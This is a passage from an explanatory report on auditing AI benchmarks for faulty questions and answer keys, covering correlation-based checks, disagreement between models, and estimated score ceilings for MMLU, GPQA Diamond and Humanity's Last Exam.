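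The study also tested whether evidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. When models were given retrieved evidence against their shared answer, they abandoned 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. Simply instructing a model to argue the opposite side changed none of the 746 shared answers tested. An auditor could use such evidence to decide which questions to review first, but the models kept most of their wrong answers even after seeing it.

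Replacing the two experts in the audit with two models is risky for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues calculate what share of the better checker's mistakes a second checker exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − (share of false claims both accept) / (share the better checker accepts)

In the earlier example, the weaker model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the better one accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, the weaker model catches 90 percent of the better one's mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it catches only about half.

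### Statistical checks on individual questions

A wrong answer key can also affect how scores differ between strong and weak models, even if models do not agree on one answer. Strong models normally answer a question correctly more often than weak ones, but if the key is wrong, strong models may lose the point more often.

For example, suppose 80 models take a test. On one question, 20 of the 40 weaker models match the answer key, but only 10 of the 40 stronger ones do. The correlation between being in the stronger half and matching the key is −0.26, and the negative sign suggests that someone should check the question.

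Truong and colleagues derive this test from the assumption that a model's total score captures everything relevant about its ability. That assumption leads to the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Every question should then correlate positively with the total score and with every other question. Truong and colleagues checked this with three measures, one of how a question relates to the total score and two of how it relates to the remaining questions.

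Reviewers examined the 50 questions that one of the checks ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the check worked best, 42 of the 50 (84 percent) were faulty. That figure does not estimate the benchmark's overall fault rate, because the check selects the most suspicious questions. In GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed.

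The three checks flagged different questions, and none found every known fault in GSM8K. The checks also need results from many varied models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training provide less independent evidence.

The assumption that sound questions correlate positively with one another can fail. If a mathematics benchmark includes a few history questions, models that are good at mathematics may do relatively badly on them. The history questions could then correlate negatively with the others even though their answer keys are correct.

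These checks also cannot detect a faulty question if every model gets the same result on it, because a correlation requires variation. They would miss any faults in the 107 medical questions that all twelve models got wrong. Checking whether the models agree on another answer works well for such questions.

Truong and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to review 100 GSM8K questions, using sample responses as well as the answer key. About 30 were faulty, and roughly 28 of those had only a grading problem, like the rejected "$7.00" mentioned earlier. An auditor who reads only the questions and answers would miss nearly all of these faults, so the procedure above tests the grader separately.

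Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, made multiple-choice questions very easy by replacing the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities. They then determined three small models' answers from the probabilities the models assigned to each option. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.2 to 98.6 percent. Any question the models still answered incorrectly became a candidate for review.

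Across samples from four benchmarks, 30 questions remained, but only nine had a possible fault. The other 21 remained because of how the method works. Fifteen of these asked for an exception, such as which option does not belong, so a city name could be a correct answer.

Song and Park then compared the method with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, nine of which the experts had marked as faulty. The method flagged two questions, both faulty. Adding a language model that judged the clarity of each question and its options raised the total to 11 flags, four of them correct. The method alone found 22 percent of the faults, and the combination found 44 percent, but with only nine known faults the true shares could be anywhere from about 6 to 73 percent. Faults were also rarer in this sample than in MMLU-Redux as a whole (2.4 percent of questions compared with more than 9 percent).

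All these methods help auditors find faults faster, but auditors still need to check a random sample of the questions that were not flagged to estimate the highest attainable score.

### Current scores and estimated ceilings

The table compares recent scores with rough ceilings for a perfect system that loses every faulty question:

| Benchmark | Estimated share of faulty questions | Ceiling if all are lost | High recent score |
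|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | 93.5% | Above 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | About 8% | 92% | 96.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.4% to about 26% | 74% to 84.6% | 74.2% |

MMLU's ceiling is probably higher than 93.5 percent because a perfect system would get some of the unclear questions right. If it got all of them right and lost only the estimated 2.9 percent with wrong answer keys, it would score 97.1 percent. Scores in the low nineties could therefore be very close to the ceiling or several points below it.

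LLM Stats' *MMLU-Redux* lists a highest score of 95.0 percent on the corrected benchmark. If the MMLU-Redux reviewers examined all 5,406 questions in Yue and Vance's comparison, about 73 of the estimated 158 wrong keys remain, or 1.4 percent of the questions. Wrong keys alone would then not explain the 5-point gap between the highest score and 100 percent.

The top score on GPQA Diamond is above the simple ceiling. labindex, an online guide to AI benchmarks, reports that Epoch AI estimated that about 8 percent of the questions may be invalid, and another labindex page puts the resulting ceiling at about 95 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

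If 16 of the 198 questions were faulty, a system that answered the other 182 correctly and guessed on the faulty ones would average about 186 correct, or 93.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to about 191 correct answers. Even if it answered every sound question correctly, it must have matched the answer key on at least nine of the faulty ones. The chance of doing that by guessing is less than 1 percent.

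When a model scores above an estimated ceiling, the simplest explanation is that fewer questions are faulty than the estimate suggests, or that the listed answer is still recognizable despite the fault, as in GPQA's question about Kraus operators. The model may also have learned some of the listed answers during training. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the model didn't lose the full 8 percent.

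Humanity's Last Exam has the widest range of estimated ceilings because audits disagree about how many of its questions are faulty. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. That would be about the highest attainable score if 26 percent of the questions were faulty and the model was marked wrong on all of them.

But models do not lose every point on faulty questions. In the HLE-Verified study, GPT-5.2 matched the original key on 14.4 percent of the questions whose text or answer later changed. A system that did the same and got everything else right would score about 78 percent if 26 percent of questions were faulty, and about 87 percent if 15.4 percent were. Claude Fable 5.2 could thus have about 4 to 13 points left to gain. This comparison is rough because the 26 percent figure covers only questions without images.

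### Why a plateau does not prove a ceiling

Scores can stop rising because the answer key is wrong on the remaining questions or because current models cannot answer them. The scores look the same in both cases.

A plateau in scores can be mistaken for the highest attainable score, as happened with GPQA Diamond. *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a summary on the website 0dev of an independent researcher's review of several benchmarks, attributes an apparent limit of 92 to 93 percent on GPQA Diamond to faulty questions. It reports that top models reached about 98 percent on the cleaned data. The summary is weak evidence because it does not name the researcher. Models have also since scored well above 93 percent on the original questions, so that level was not the ceiling.

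The summary's figures also imply that many of the faults don't lower a model's score. If 12 percent of GPQA Diamond's questions were faulty and a model scored 98 percent on the rest, the sound questions would contribute about 86 points to its overall score. To reach 93 percent overall, the model would have to match the answer key on more than half of the faulty questions.

Benchmarks often become uninformative before scores reach the ceiling. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. On its September 1 leaderboard, the top 17 models scored between 92.4 and 95.5 percent, a difference of six questions. With 198 questions, a score of 95 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the test can hardly separate these models even if every answer in the key is correct. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* also describes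 GPQA as clearly saturated.

A better test is whether strong models miss the same questions. If faulty keys alone kept two models at 93 percent, both should miss largely the same 7 percent of questions. If they share only 3 percent, at least one model answered each of the other 97 percent correctly, and 93 percent is unlikely to be the limit. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA can disagree, so equal scores don't mean that models miss the same questions.

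Strong models may all miss a question because its answer key is wrong or because they share a weakness, so experts have to check these questions. If most of the answer keys turn out to be right, the plateau in scores reflects the models' limits.

Running a model many times can reveal which questions it sometimes solves. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once appeared to level off below 50 percent over 32 runs. Adding runs of other models raised the share to 57 percent, and Epoch AI guessed that it would stay below 70 percent even with unlimited runs.

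The title attributes this limit to the models, but Epoch AI later found errors in 42 percent of the problems. Its corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Faulty problems therefore explained part of the apparent limit, but the published figures do not show how much.

Repeated runs are much less useful for multiple-choice tests. A system that guesses randomly among four options has a 99.99 percent chance of choosing the listed answer at least once in 32 attempts, even if that answer is wrong.
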